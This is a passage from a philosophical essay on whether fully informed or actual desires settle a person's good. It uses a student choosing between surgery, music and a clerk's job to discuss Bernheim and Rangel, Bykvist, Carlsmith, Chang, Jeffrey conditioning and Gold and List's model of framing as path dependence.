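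*x P*\* *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

If the person would choose *y* from a set in at least one situation in *G*, *P*\* doesn't rank anything else in that set above *y*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that *P*\* leaves unranked.

Unlike the rule for Ana, *P*\* isn't always transitive. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple, but takes the apple when offered all three. She never chooses the banana when the apple is available, or the cherry when the banana is available, so *P*\* ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the cherry. But it doesn't rank the apple against the cherry, because she sometimes chooses each over the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that *P*\* has no cycles, so any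 finite set contains an option that *P*\* ranks nothing above.

The rule for Ana avoids this problem because each informed self has a consistent ranking. Suppose each ancillary condition gives a person a consistent ranking, and every condition can occur with every set of options. Then *P*\* ranks one option above another only when all the person's "selves", one for each condition, agree on that ranking. Replacing the conditions with admissible procedures gives the rule for Ana.

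Unlike a full-information theory, Bernheim and Rangel's method starts from actual choices. If Lonnie chose milk in every frame, *P*\* would rank milk above the clear fluids that would help him. Bernheim and Rangel can avoid this result by leaving out choices in which a person misunderstands the options or wrongly predicts the consequences. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The more such choices an economist leaves out, the closer the method comes to a full-information theory, and the more the economist has to decide what counts as understanding the options.

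### More procedures, fewer comparisons

Adding another procedure can easily make a determinate comparison indeterminate, but never the reverse, because anything that all the members of a larger group agree on is also agreed on by all the members of any smaller group within it. Suppose that on a fourth procedure Ana studies the clerk's job first, comes to love having her evenings free, and rates the clerk's job 60, music 55 and surgery 50. All the rule's earlier results are then lost, since no career is determinately better than any other and it is no longer determinate that either surgery or music is best.

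Even an extremely rare procedure can prevent agreement. If every order of Ana's thirty facts were admissible and one in a trillion led her to prefer the clerk's job to surgery, about 2.7 × 10²⁰ orders would produce that preference, and any one of them would be enough to prevent agreement. Bernheim and Rangel similarly warn that if *G* included every conceivable situation, choice might be "essentially useless as a normative guide".

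One reply is that the number of informed selves doesn't matter if their views are close enough. Suppose each career has a common value, and every informed Ana scores the career within 5 points of it. If the common values of two careers are more than 10 points apart, all the informed Anas must rank them the same way, whether there are three Anas or 10³². Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that as a person's choices under all ancillary conditions approach those that would maximize a single utility function, *P*\* approaches the ranking that the function gives.

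They also describe a case in which the planner needs to check only the extremes. A person values a bundle of two goods, *y* and *z*, at *u*(*y*) + *dv*(*z*), where *d* depends on an irrelevant number the person has just seen and lies between a lowest and a highest value. The difference in value between two bundles changes linearly with *d*, so a bundle that is better at both the lowest and the highest *d* is better at every *d* in between.

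This reply is convincing if order effects are small, but that is a psychological claim that needs evidence. A lesson that changes what Ana cares about could shift her scores by much more than 5 points.

A defender can also say that a procedure should have a veto even if it is rare. If the Ana who prefers the clerk's job misunderstood surgery, or became informed in some unacceptable way, the theorist should exclude the procedure that produced her. Otherwise, she knows as much as any other informed Ana, and it is hard to see why it should matter that few procedures produce her. This reply is consistent, but it makes the rule only as useful as the theorist's grounds for excluding procedures.

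### An unclear boundary

Those grounds won't always give a clear answer. Suppose Ana may properly watch the recording of a failed operation five times, but fifty viewings would numb her. Twenty viewings might be a borderline case. If she would prefer the clerk's job to surgery after twenty, and only then, it is unclear whether surgery is determinately better for her than the clerk's job.

A theorist can partly handle this with two sets of procedures. *P*⁻ contains the clearly admissible procedures, and *P*⁺ contains every procedure that isn't clearly inadmissible. If every ranking from *P*⁺ puts surgery above the clerk's job, surgery is determinately better wherever the theorist draws the line between admissible and inadmissible procedures. If some ranking from *P*⁻ doesn't, then wherever the line falls, surgery isn't determinately better. The case is unclear when the only rankings that don't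 put surgery higher come from procedures in *P*⁺ but not in *P*⁻. Ana's twenty viewings make surgery and the clerk's job one of these unclear cases.

"Clearly admissible" is also vague, so the same question arises about the edges of the two sets. Most vague words have this problem, and people still manage to use them. If almost every imaginable procedure gives the same result for a comparison, that result is safe wherever the edges are. But if Williams is right about imagination, there may be many borderline procedures, particularly those that change what a person wants for its own sake. Ana's difficult choice depends on these procedures more than Lonnie's does.

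### Weighting the procedures

A theorist could remove the veto by weighting the procedures and requiring less than complete agreement. If Ana's original three procedures had equal weight, a simple majority would rank surgery first, music second and the clerk's job last.

Majorities can also produce circles. Suppose that one informed Ana ranks surgery first, music second and the clerk's job third, another ranks music first, the clerk's job second and surgery third, and another ranks the clerk's job first, surgery second and music third. Two thirds of them prefer surgery to music, two thirds music to the clerk's job, and two thirds the clerk's job to surgery. Requiring more than two thirds of the weight prevents circles among three options, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity. If 95 percent of the weight favors *x* over *y* and 95 percent favors *y* over *z*, as little as 90 percent may favor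 *x* over *z*. A 95 percent threshold would then leave *x* and *z* unranked.

The weights also need a justification. Bernheim and Rangel consider following whatever a person chooses most often, but object that there are many ways to count. If Ana has ten facts to learn about each career and every order is equally likely, she starts with a fact about music a third of the time. If the theorist splits each music fact into two, she starts with a music fact half the time, although she learns nothing more. Weighting procedures by how often people actually go through them would avoid this, but would make Ana's good depend on which courses local colleges offer.

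They also object that a rare situation may be the one in which a person chooses best, for example because people usually misunderstand their options unless someone explains them in a particular way. This is less of a problem for a full-information theory. A procedure that leaves Ana with a misunderstanding is inadmissible, so the theorist can exclude it rather than outweigh it. But accuracy is no basis for weighting procedures that are all accurate, just as it was no basis for choosing between them.

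Ana could choose the weights herself, but her choice could also depend on which career she had studied first. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar proposal, in which people settle their conflicting choices by choosing between them. They reply that this is just one more choice. Adding it to *G* can only leave *P*\* the same or make it rank fewer pairs, unless the economist lets the new choice overrule the others, which their framework gives no reason to do.

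## Relying on actual desires or on the person's own decision

The unanimity rule leaves Ana's choice between surgery and music open, and weighting her informed selves only shifts the dispute to what the weights should be. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to consult informed selves at all, and they rely instead on the desires people actually have. Others hold that when Ana's informed selves disagree, she can settle the matter by deciding for herself.

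### Mistakes about means

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), Mark Murphy argues that the usual reasons for idealizing desires don't support doing so. Idealized theories face serious objections, so he would drop the idealization instead of repairing it. Enoch also thinks idealization lacks a good justification, but Sobel reports that Enoch considers theories based on actual desires hopeless because they give the wrong verdicts.

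A defender of actual desires therefore needs another way to deal with mistakes. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of someone who wants a wrench only because he wrongly believes it will do a certain job. Getting the wrench doesn't improve his situation. The theorist can explain this by counting only desires for things wanted for their own sake, since the man wants the wrench only for a job it won't do.

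According to Heathwood, Murphy goes further and denies that there are any desires for means. If he is right, the man has a desire to finish the job and a false belief about wrenches. Correcting the belief leaves the desire unchanged, so nobody has to ask what a better-informed version of him would want. Heathwood has a doubt about ignoring desires for means, because a father who wants to see A's on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only as a means to something else.

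Separating ends from means doesn't deal with every mistake. Someone with a new and undetected allergy to cherries may want a slice of cherry pie for its own sake. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that satisfying such a desire does harm by frustrating later desires, and a defender of actual desires can say the same about Lonnie's milk. On the simple theory he defends, satisfying a desire adds its intensity to the value of a life, and frustrating it subtracts the same amount. The value of the whole life is the sum of these amounts.

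Heathwood applies this to a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 10, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 30. Drinking gives 10 − 30 = −20, while going thirsty gives −10, so he does better not to drink. But if we compare only the first few minutes, before he would fall ill, he is better off drinking, with 10 rather than −10. Heathwood thinks this is the right result, because only the consequences of drinking were bad. He treats the desire to avoid a dentist's drill the same way.

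Heathwood's reply relies only on the desires that the man will actually have when he is ill. A full-information theorist has to predict that the man would lose his desire to drink if he knew about the pollution, or that his informed self would advise him against drinking.

### Things a person doesn't yet want

A person can also fail to want something because of ignorance. In Noggle's example, Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, although a cat would make him much happier. A defender of actual desires can point out that Dave already wants company and doesn't know that a cat would provide it. On this view, his mistake is about means, like the mistake about the wrench.

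This works less well when experience creates the desire. Noggle mentions someone who believes his friends when they say opera would enrich his life, but won't want to go until he has heard some. Other people would have to change their characters first, such as a shy person who might love being a stand-up comedian if she became more confident.

Noggle describes how such cases lead theorists from correcting false beliefs to adding information, then experience and training, and finally the right character. They must then say which character is right. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for business school. No neutral standard shows which of these changes would be an improvement. He suspects that theorists keep adding conditions because they treat desires like beliefs. Ideal conditions for belief can remove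 everything peculiar to one person's point of view because truth is the same for everyone, whereas what is good differs from person to person.

Noggle's own solution is to rely on the central concerns that make up a person's identity rather than her more peripheral ones. That could help someone whose identity is settled. But Ana is nineteen and may not yet have any central concern that favors surgery over music, though either career would probably give her new central concerns.

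In *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), Eden Lin offers another way to handle desires that people don't yet have. He argues that whether something is good for a person depends on her attitude in the situation where she gets it. If the person in Sobel's pineapple example ate some, she would like it, and that is enough to make eating it good for her. Lin's theory depends on what she would be like after a bite of pineapple, which is a much smaller change than becoming fully informed.

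His view also suggests an answer to a worry about people who have adapted to oppression and want very little. Many theorists cite such people as a reason to idealize, since satisfying their few desires doesn't seem to be enough for a good life. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that these cases count against idealizing. He holds that it is wrong to erase or replace the adapted attitudes, and that a theory without idealization can explain why more is good for these people than those attitudes reflect. On Lin's view, for example, an education could be good for a woman who has stopped wanting one, if she would value it once she had it.

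### When the life changes the desires

Ana's actual desires would be a more determinate standard than her informed ones if they stayed the same whatever she did. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives two examples in which a person's preferences depend on what he chooses. In the first, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he chooses. In the second, a person will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single.

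Bykvist represents such cases with a grid. Suppose Ana would have the following attitudes toward her three possible lives. Positive numbers mean she favors a life, negative numbers mean she is against it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| Life she leads | Attitude to surgeon's life | Attitude to musician's life | Attitude to clerk's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 60 | 20 | −10 |
| Musician | 15 | 70 | −20 |
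| Clerk | 30 | 25 | 10 |

If Ana's good depends on the attitudes she actually has, whichever career she takes up, surgery or music, will be the best one for her. Bykvist objects that this makes the theory useless for deciding, because Ana would have to know which career she was going to take up before she could work out which was best, and by then she would have nothing left to deliberate about.

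One way to avoid this is to use only the attitudes she actually has, even when judging lives she doesn't lead. If she becomes a surgeon, only the surgeon's attitudes determine how good the musician's life would have been for her, even though she would have loved that life as a musician. Bykvist thinks this gives up a main attraction of desire theories, that they adjust to what a person would be like.

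He also asks whether it would help to tell each possible self how its attitudes would change. Sometimes it would. A bachelor who wants to be married only if he would go on wanting it might lose interest when he learns that, once married, he wouldn't. But ideals, such as Gibbard's opposition to cruelty, don't usually come with this condition, so the possible selves of someone who holds them may still disagree after getting this information.

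Bykvist himself proposes that each possible self judge only the life it leads. A life is better for Ana the more she would favor it while leading it. In the table, this means comparing the numbers on the diagonal: 60 for surgery, 70 for music and 10 for the clerk's job. Music is therefore best for her, whichever career she takes up.

This answer conflicts with unanimity. Suppose that if Ana led the first of two lives, she would be indifferent to it, rating it at 0, and would rate the second at −2. If she led the second life, she would rate the first at 8 and the second at 6. She would prefer the first life either way, but she would be indifferent to it while living it, whereas she would be glad of the second while living that. Bykvist concludes that the second life is better for her and that agreement between the two selves doesn't settle which life is better. This is a problem for the unanimity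 rule if Ana's informed selves are the people she would become by living the lives. If they are instead observers who have only learned about the lives, a theorist could say that she would just be harder to please in the first life.

Ranking two lives by the agreement of only the two selves who would live them can also produce circular preferences. Bykvist gives an example with three lives, *a*, *b* and *c*. In *a* the person ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*; in *b* she ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*; and in *c* she ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The selves in *a* and *b* both prefer *a* to *b*, the selves in *b* and *c* both prefer *b* to *c*, and the selves in *c* and *a* both prefer *c* to *a*. The unanimity rule avoids this circle because it requires all the selves to agree about each pair, and here the third self always disagrees.

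Bykvist's diagonal makes Ana's good less dependent on the order in which she learns things. A complete life includes everything that happens in it, so a surgeon's life that began with a year of music is a different life from one that didn't, and each has its own place on the diagonal. But the diagonal doesn't settle which surgeon's life she would have if she chose surgery. She might love the work after training in a friendly hospital and merely put up with it after training in a harsh one, and there may be no fact about which would happen. A theory that identified her good with pleasure would face the same difficulty, since the pleasure she would get from a choice also depends on what would follow from it.

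The comparison between selves is harder to defend. A defender has to explain what it means for the musician's 70 to be more than the surgeon's 60 when no single person has both attitudes. Bykvist replies that people compare attitudes all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers its own life to something it is indifferent to. This still requires a common unit for the two selves' preferences. Without one, the theory can only separate lives that Ana would favor from those she would be indifferent to or against. She would favor all three careers in the table, so the theory could no longer rank even the clerk's job below the others.

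The model also leaves out changes within a life, because Bykvist assumes that a person's attitude to her life stays the same throughout it. In an example from Heathwood, someone wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It seems best for him to stay on the ground, unless he will regret it for years, in which case perhaps he should make himself jump. He actually has all of these desires, so a theorist still has to decide which of them count.

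Relying on actual desires also favors lives that make people easy to please. If ten years in the town office lowered Ana's expectations so far that she rated her life at 90, the clerk's job would rank highest. Bykvist limits his model to desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude Ana's. But those conditions need explaining too, and different ways of becoming autonomous could leave her with different desires. Relying on actual desires avoids having to choose a route to full information, but it doesn't give a single standard for people whose choice of life will change what they want, unless something like Bykvist's comparison between selves makes sense.

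### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists have had a similar dispute. People's stated preferences often depend on how they are asked, so many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach relies on an odd picture of human beings. It treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does.

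They deny that psychology gives us reason to believe in this inner agent. A cafeteria customer might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. He may know what both are like and make no mistake in reasoning. If so, correcting errors won't reveal whether he "really" prefers cake, because he may have no underlying preference. Ana could be like this customer, with her choice depending on the order of her lessons as his depends on the order of the food.

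Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. This fits his wider view that preferences are evidence of what is good for people but don't make things good for them. A preference based on a false belief is poor evidence, so an economist has a reason to discount it, even if the corrected preferences might be inconsistent.

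This seems a good defense of the economists' practice, but full-information theorists can't use it, because they don't treat informed desires as evidence of an independent good. If removing Ana's errors leaves her with two sets of preferences, Hausman can say that the evidence is mixed, while a full-information theorist has to say that her good is unsettled or find some other way to settle it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a consistent ranking will remain once a person's errors are gone. It doesn't show that nobody has stable preferences, since a customer might choose water over bleach wherever the two were placed on the counter. Sugden himself wants economists to care less about satisfying preferences and more about giving people opportunities to get whatever they might want. This approach leaves the choice to the person but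 doesn't tell her how to make it.

### Deciding instead of finding out

Carlsmith thinks that people who look to an idealized self for answers are often trying to conform to a standard when they need to create one. He gives the example of someone who believes that what is good is whatever she would believe to be good if she were fully informed. Suppose she becomes fully informed and asks whether pleasure is good. Because she is fully informed, the answer depends on whether she now believes it is good, which is what she is still trying to decide.

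He grants that a theory based on desires can avoid this circle, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. The example is meant to show that such a person knows how to defer to a better-informed version of herself, but doesn't know how to choose once she is that version and has nobody left to defer to.

Carlsmith says that theorists who idealize hope a person's present attitudes already determine who she would become, as a seed determines a tree. He doubts that this is true of everyone. If it isn't true of Ana, there may be no fact about whether she is a surgeon or a musician at heart, and she will have to make herself one or the other. She can still listen to her informed selves, but only as advisers. Carlsmith treats his own imagined selves this way. He sometimes pictures a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time. He trusts it a good deal,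 but less as he imagines it building civilizations and becoming too strange for him to understand.

Carlsmith applies the same view even when all the informed selves agree. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and the parts of his character that led to it. A response to indeterminacy doesn't need to go this far. If Lonnie could reject his informed self's advice about milk simply by deciding to, the theory would no longer explain why he was making a mistake. A more cautious version would let people decide only where their informed selves disagree.

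Ruth Chang's view has a limit of this kind. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she distinguishes reasons a person finds already given from reasons she creates by committing herself to something. Commitment can create reasons only when the given ones don't settle the choice, as may happen when two options are on a par. If Ana's given reasons don't settle whether she should be a surgeon or a musician, she can commit herself to surgery, which gives her a new reason to be a surgeon. She can't do the same for the clerk's job if the given reasons already count decisively against it.

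Whether this fits Ana's case depends on why surgery and music are unranked. If neither is better, her given reasons have run out and she is free to commit herself. On Broome's view, however, it is vague which career is better, so it may also be vague whether her given reasons have run out. Ana could still make up her mind, but on Chang's account it would then be unclear whether her commitment could give her a new reason.

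Even if committing herself to surgery gives Ana a reason to become a surgeon, it might not make her life better, because she might be miserable as one. A theory of her good must also claim that getting what she is committed to makes her life go better. A defender could accept this for commitments that she keeps and still cares about. Surgery would then become better for her partly because she chose it and partly because of what she later made of it.

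### Arbitrary choices and chance beginnings

Someone could object that such a commitment is no better than tossing a coin. If Ana has a good reason to commit to surgery instead of music, it should already have counted among her given reasons, and they would have settled the choice. Otherwise, her commitment seems arbitrary.

Carlsmith admits that he has no complete answer to this. He says that such a choice differs from picking between identical items because it doesn't leave the person indifferent. Ana wouldn't mind if someone swapped a textbook she had picked by coin toss for an identical copy, but once she had committed to surgery, she would mind very much if someone enrolled her in a conservatory.

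But this is a difference in how she feels after the choice, and the objection is about the choice itself. The better reply may be to accept that she had no decisive reason to choose surgery and deny that this is a fault. People commit to a spouse or a friend without believing that nobody else would have been as good, and the commitment still changes what they have reason to do. An arbitrary result is a more serious problem for a full-information theory, because there the result was supposed to be the correct answer to Ana's question.

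Relying on her decision instead of her informed desires doesn't remove order effects, because her decision may also depend on what she studies first. If she starts with surgery, she may commit herself to surgery, and if she starts with music, to music. Carlsmith himself guesses that individual people's reflection would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

A full-information theory gives conflicting answers if Ana could have become informed by either route, but a theory based on her decision needs only the one she actually makes. Once she has decided, the fact that she might have decided otherwise doesn't leave her good undefined, just as the fact that she might have married someone else doesn't make it unclear whom she married.

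A drawback of the theory is that it gives her little guidance before she decides. If Ana asks which career would be better for her, she can use it to rule out the clerk's job and learn what the other two would be like, but then she has to decide. Bykvist objected that a standard that depends on what a person will choose can't help her choose. Carlsmith can reply that by this stage she isn't trying to find out a fact. That seems right, but he would then be conceding that her question had no answer when she asked it.

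Path dependence also lets other people steer the decision. Suppose a recruiter for the hospital knows that students usually commit to whatever they study first, so he has Ana study surgery first. He tells her nothing false and leaves nothing out. If her commitment gives her a reason to be a surgeon no matter how she came to make it, the recruiter has made surgery better for her. Most people would add that a decision counts only if she makes it in a suitable way, and a theorist would then have to say which ways are suitable.

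One modest condition is that Ana should know how the order has affected her. Before deciding, she could learn that she would probably have preferred music if she had started with it. She might then discount her enthusiasm for surgery, spend some time with musicians, or decide that she wants to be a surgeon anyway. Knowing about the recruiter's plan wouldn't free her from its influence, and a second look at music would still come after her first look at surgery. But she could decide what to do about that influence, which she couldn't do while she mistook it for a discovery about herself.

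## When the order of learning changes the outcome, in theory

The recruiter's plan works only if the order of Ana's lessons still affects her after she has had them all. If the lessons change only her beliefs, their order will usually not matter once she has all the information. The order may still matter if the lessons also change what she wants, or if she settles some questions early and reasons from those answers later.

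### Learning that changes only beliefs

Suppose that Ana is a Bayesian agent, someone who revises her degrees of belief by the rules of probability, and that nothing she learns changes how much she values any outcome. She wants to know whether she has the talent to succeed as a surgeon, and she starts with odds of 1 to 1. Then she gets two pieces of evidence. She does well on a dexterity test, which is three times as likely for people with the talent as for people without it. She also makes a poor impression during a trial week at a hospital, which is half as likely for people with the talent. These figures, 3 and 1/2, are called likelihood ratios, and she multiplies her odds by each of them:

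Test, then trial week: 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/2

Trial week, then test: 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 3/2

In either order, she ends with odds of 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance of success. If she values success as a surgeon at 100, failure at 20 and a musician's life at 65, surgery has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, so she prefers it. Halfway through, however, her preference depended on the order. Surgery had an expected value of 80 after the test alone, but about 47 after the trial week alone, when she would have preferred music. Defenders of convergence expect such differences while a person is only half informed.

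The two pieces of evidence may overlap, for instance if the surgeons at the hospital had seen her test result. The likelihood ratio of whichever piece she gets second then depends on the other, but the order still makes no difference to her final odds, because those depend on how likely the evidence as a whole is if she has the talent and if she doesn't. With full information, she would know whether she would succeed, so even her starting odds would stop mattering, unless she had begun by being certain of something false.

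### Evidence that leaves her unsure

This result assumes that Ana becomes certain of each piece of evidence, but often she won't. She might glimpse a surgeon's expression and be unsure whether it showed approval. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The person decides how probable the uncertain proposition now is, then adjusts her other beliefs to fit. She doesn't change how likely she thinks each of those beliefs is if the proposition is true, or how likely she thinks it is if the proposition is false.

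Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of learning can change what a person ends up believing. Suppose one impression leads Ana to put the chance that she has the talent at 80 percent, and another leads her to put it at 30 percent. If she adopts each figure as it comes, she ends up with whichever figure came last.

Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* traces the standard explanation to letters that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap pointed out that the new figure reflects the person's earlier beliefs as well as the new impression. An impression that takes Ana from 80 percent down to 30 must be much stronger than one that takes her from 50 to 30. So swapping the two figures doesn't give her the same evidence in a different order.

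The remedy is to measure an impression by its Bayes factor, the ratio of her new odds to her old odds. If she starts at 50 percent, the move to 80 percent takes her odds from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. The move from 80 to 30 percent takes them from 4 to 3/7, a factor of 3/28. She ends at 30 percent whichever factor she applies first. The ratio has to use odds rather than probabilities. Jeffrey at first used ratios of probabilities, and Wagner shows that these can produce figures that don't add up to 1, much as doubling a probability of 60 percent would give 120 percent.

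Philosophers still disagree about whether the rule is defective. Marc Lange defended it by arguing that reversing the figures doesn't reverse the experiences behind them. Cassell (2019) replies in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* that this defense shows that the rule takes the wrong kind of input. Neither position gives much support to the worry about Ana. If identical impressions have identical Bayes factors, their order doesn't affect the result. Besides, a fully informed Ana would be certain of the facts. The problem is more serious for theories that require less than full information, as Norlin suggested, because the informed selves they describe would still rely on uncertain impressions.

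### Experiences that change a desire

A Bayesian agent with fixed values resembles Lonnie, who learns how to get what he already wants. Ana's lessons may also change her goals, and this is not incoherent. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) sets out precise conditions under which a person's preferences fit a model where the information she chooses to gather affects both her beliefs and how much she values things. For example, she might value a success more if it came from a well-informed choice than from luck. The model covers which information she chooses, but not the order in which she takes it in.

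A simple model shows how order could matter. Suppose Ana's desire to be a surgeon has a strength of 10. Experience *A*, watching an operation fail, halves the desire. Experience *B*, meeting a patient whose life a surgeon saved, adds 4 to it.

*A*, then *B*: 10 ÷ 2 + 4 = 9

*B*, then *A*: (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7

If her desire to be a musician stays at 7.5, she will prefer surgery after the first sequence and music after the second, even though both sequences give her the same experiences and facts. The order matters because halving takes more away from a strong desire than from a weak one, and meeting the patient first strengthens her desire to be a surgeon before it is halved.

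Brandt's requirement of repetition nearly eliminates the influence of Ana's starting desire, but not the influence of order. If she goes through *A* and then *B* repeatedly, the strength of her desire at the end of each round is 9, 8.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching 8. If she goes through *B* and then *A*, it is 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on, approaching 4. Even if her desire had started at 100, after ten rounds it would be about 8.1 in the first order and 4.1 in the second. The rival desire of 7.5 therefore still wins only if *B* comes first.

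In the long run, both sequences alternate between 4 and 8 and differ only in which experience came last, so the disagreement becomes Loeb's question of when to stop. A theorist could average the two values to get 6 and conclude that Ana prefers music, but averaging is an extra rule that would need its own justification.

In other versions of the model, the order makes no difference. This is so if both experiences add a fixed amount to the desire, both multiply it by a fixed amount, or both draw it toward the same level. Suppose that level is 6, and that *A* removes half of the distance to it and *B* removes three quarters. Starting from 10, Ana is 4 away. *A* and then *B* reduce the distance to 2 and then 0.5, while *B* and then *A* reduce it to 1 and then 0.5. She ends at 6.5 either way, and repeating the experiences would bring her arbitrarily close to 6. This is the valley that defenders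 of convergence have in mind, in which Ana's temperament determines where the bottom is. Their argument requires her experiences to draw the desire toward the same level, however many she has.

A different assumption gives early lessons a permanent advantage. Suppose each lesson about a career adds 2 to Ana's desire for it if she wants that career at least as much as the other, but only 1 if she wants it less. Both desires start at zero. After ten lessons about surgery and then ten about music, her desire for surgery is 20 and her desire for music is 10. If she starts with music, the figures are reversed. If she starts with surgery and later repeats all twenty lessons, she ends with 40 for surgery and 20 for music, whichever career she studies first the second time. The extra learning widens the gap from 10 to 20. This is a numerical version of a premise of Carlsmith's argument, that what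 a person already cares about affects how she responds to what she learns next.

Depending on the model, more information could bring Ana's possible selves closer together, leave them a fixed distance apart or move them further apart. We can't tell which will happen just from the assumption that she eventually learns everything.

### Judging one proposition at a time

The order can matter even if nothing Ana learns changes the strength of her desires. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List 2004) describes a person who must decide whether to accept a target proposition, such as "surgery is preferable to music". Before deciding, she considers background propositions, some about facts and some about what matters.

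She has an initial disposition toward each proposition, which is the judgment she would make if she considered it by itself. She then takes the propositions one at a time, and the order in which she does so is her decision path. At each step she follows what Gold and List call the modus ponens rule:

- If the propositions she has already accepted entail the new one, she accepts it.
- If they entail its negation, she accepts the negation, whatever her initial disposition was.
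- If they entail neither, she follows her initial disposition.

Her decision is path dependent if she would accept the target on one path and its negation on another. Gold and List use a theorem of List's to show that this can happen if and only if her initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the target. This means she is disposed to accept everything in one consistent set of propositions that entails the target, and also everything in another consistent set that entails its negation.

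To prove one direction, suppose such sets exist. She can begin with all the propositions in one of them. Because they are consistent, she accepts each in turn, and then has to accept whatever they entail. Beginning with the other set leads her to the opposite conclusion. To prove the other direction, suppose she accepts the target on one path and its negation on another. In each case, either she was already disposed to accept the conclusion, or propositions she was disposed to accept entail it. Her dispositions must therefore have been implicitly inconsistent from the start.

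This kind of inconsistency is easy to miss because a person can have it without being disposed to accept both a proposition and its negation. To find it, she might have to work out everything her judgments jointly imply.

Gold and List's simplest example uses three propositions: *P*, "if *P* then *Q*", and not-*Q*. Let *P* be "I should do the work in which I would help the most people", and let *Q* be "I should be a surgeon". Ana is disposed to accept *P*. She is also disposed to accept that if *P* is true, she should be a surgeon. But when she considers the career by itself, she is disposed to accept that she shouldn't be one. Any two of these judgments are consistent, but all three are not. Since she accepts the first two she considers, the last one always loses:

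| Proposition she considers last | What she ends up believing |
|---|---|
| Not-*Q* | She should do the most helpful work, so she should be a surgeon. |
| *P* | She shouldn't be a surgeon, so it isn't true that she should do the most helpful work. |
| If *P* then *Q* | She should do the most helpful work, but this doesn't mean that she should be a surgeon. |

There are six possible orders, two for each row. Ana concludes that she should be a surgeon in two of them and that she shouldn't in the other four. She considers all three propositions in every case, so the disagreement isn't due to her stopping early. Considering their negations as well would change nothing, because under the rule she never withdraws a judgment. In general, once a path has led to a conclusion, she can consider every remaining proposition and still keep it.

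Full information would remove some of these conflicts. True propositions can't be inconsistent with one another, so a person whose factual beliefs are all true can't have an implicit inconsistency among them. If the link between helping people and surgery is a matter of fact, an informed Ana will accept it, and the last row of the table no longer applies. She still has to give up either *P* or not-*Q*, and which one she gives up depends on the order. Neither judgment is a factual error that more information would correct, at least if Hume was right that facts alone can't settle such questions.

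Learning a fact can even bring consistent judgments into conflict. Ana's judgments that she should do the most helpful work and that she shouldn't be a surgeon were consistent until she learned that she would help the most people as a surgeon. A full-information theorist therefore can't assume that path dependence will shrink as a person learns more.

### The disease problem

Gold and List apply their model to an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and they chose between two programs. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D carried a one-third chance that nobody would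 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. In the first group, 72 percent chose A, but only 22 percent of the second group chose C. The other 78 percent chose D.

On Gold and List's account, the wording affects the choice by affecting what people think about first. People who read about saving lives may begin with these propositions:

1. The certain program is sure to save some lives.
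2. The risky program might save nobody.
3. It isn't worth running the risk that nobody will be saved.

They conclude that the certain program is better. People who read about deaths may begin elsewhere:

1. The certain program is sure to leave some people to die.
2. The risky program might mean that nobody dies.
3. It is unacceptable to leave some people to die for certain.

They conclude that the risky program is better. A person could be disposed to accept all six propositions, and the four factual ones are true. Her two principles imply opposite conclusions about which program is better, so her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent.

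In this account, people stop as soon as they reach a conclusion, but continuing wouldn't help them if they followed the modus ponens rule. Someone who started with saving lives would go on to accept the facts about deaths, then reject the principle about leaving people to die because it conflicts with what she had already accepted. She would then have considered everything relevant and would still prefer the certain program.

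Gold and List call an implicit inconsistency the logical condition for a framing effect. There is also an empirical condition, that the two wordings lead people to consider the propositions in different orders, and Gold and List say this needs more research. Kahneman and Tversky had a different explanation, that people avoid risks when they see outcomes as gains and seek risks when they see them as losses. The percentages alone don't show which account is right.

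The results also don't show anyone changing their mind, since each participant saw only one wording. But if chance doesn't explain the gap between 72 and 22 percent, the wording must have determined the choice of at least 50 in every 100 people, by the same reasoning as for Ana's two groups of students. Both groups had the same facts about the programs, although they had presumably thought very little about the principles. Gold and List explain in a similar way why people sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

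### What changes if earlier judgments can be revised

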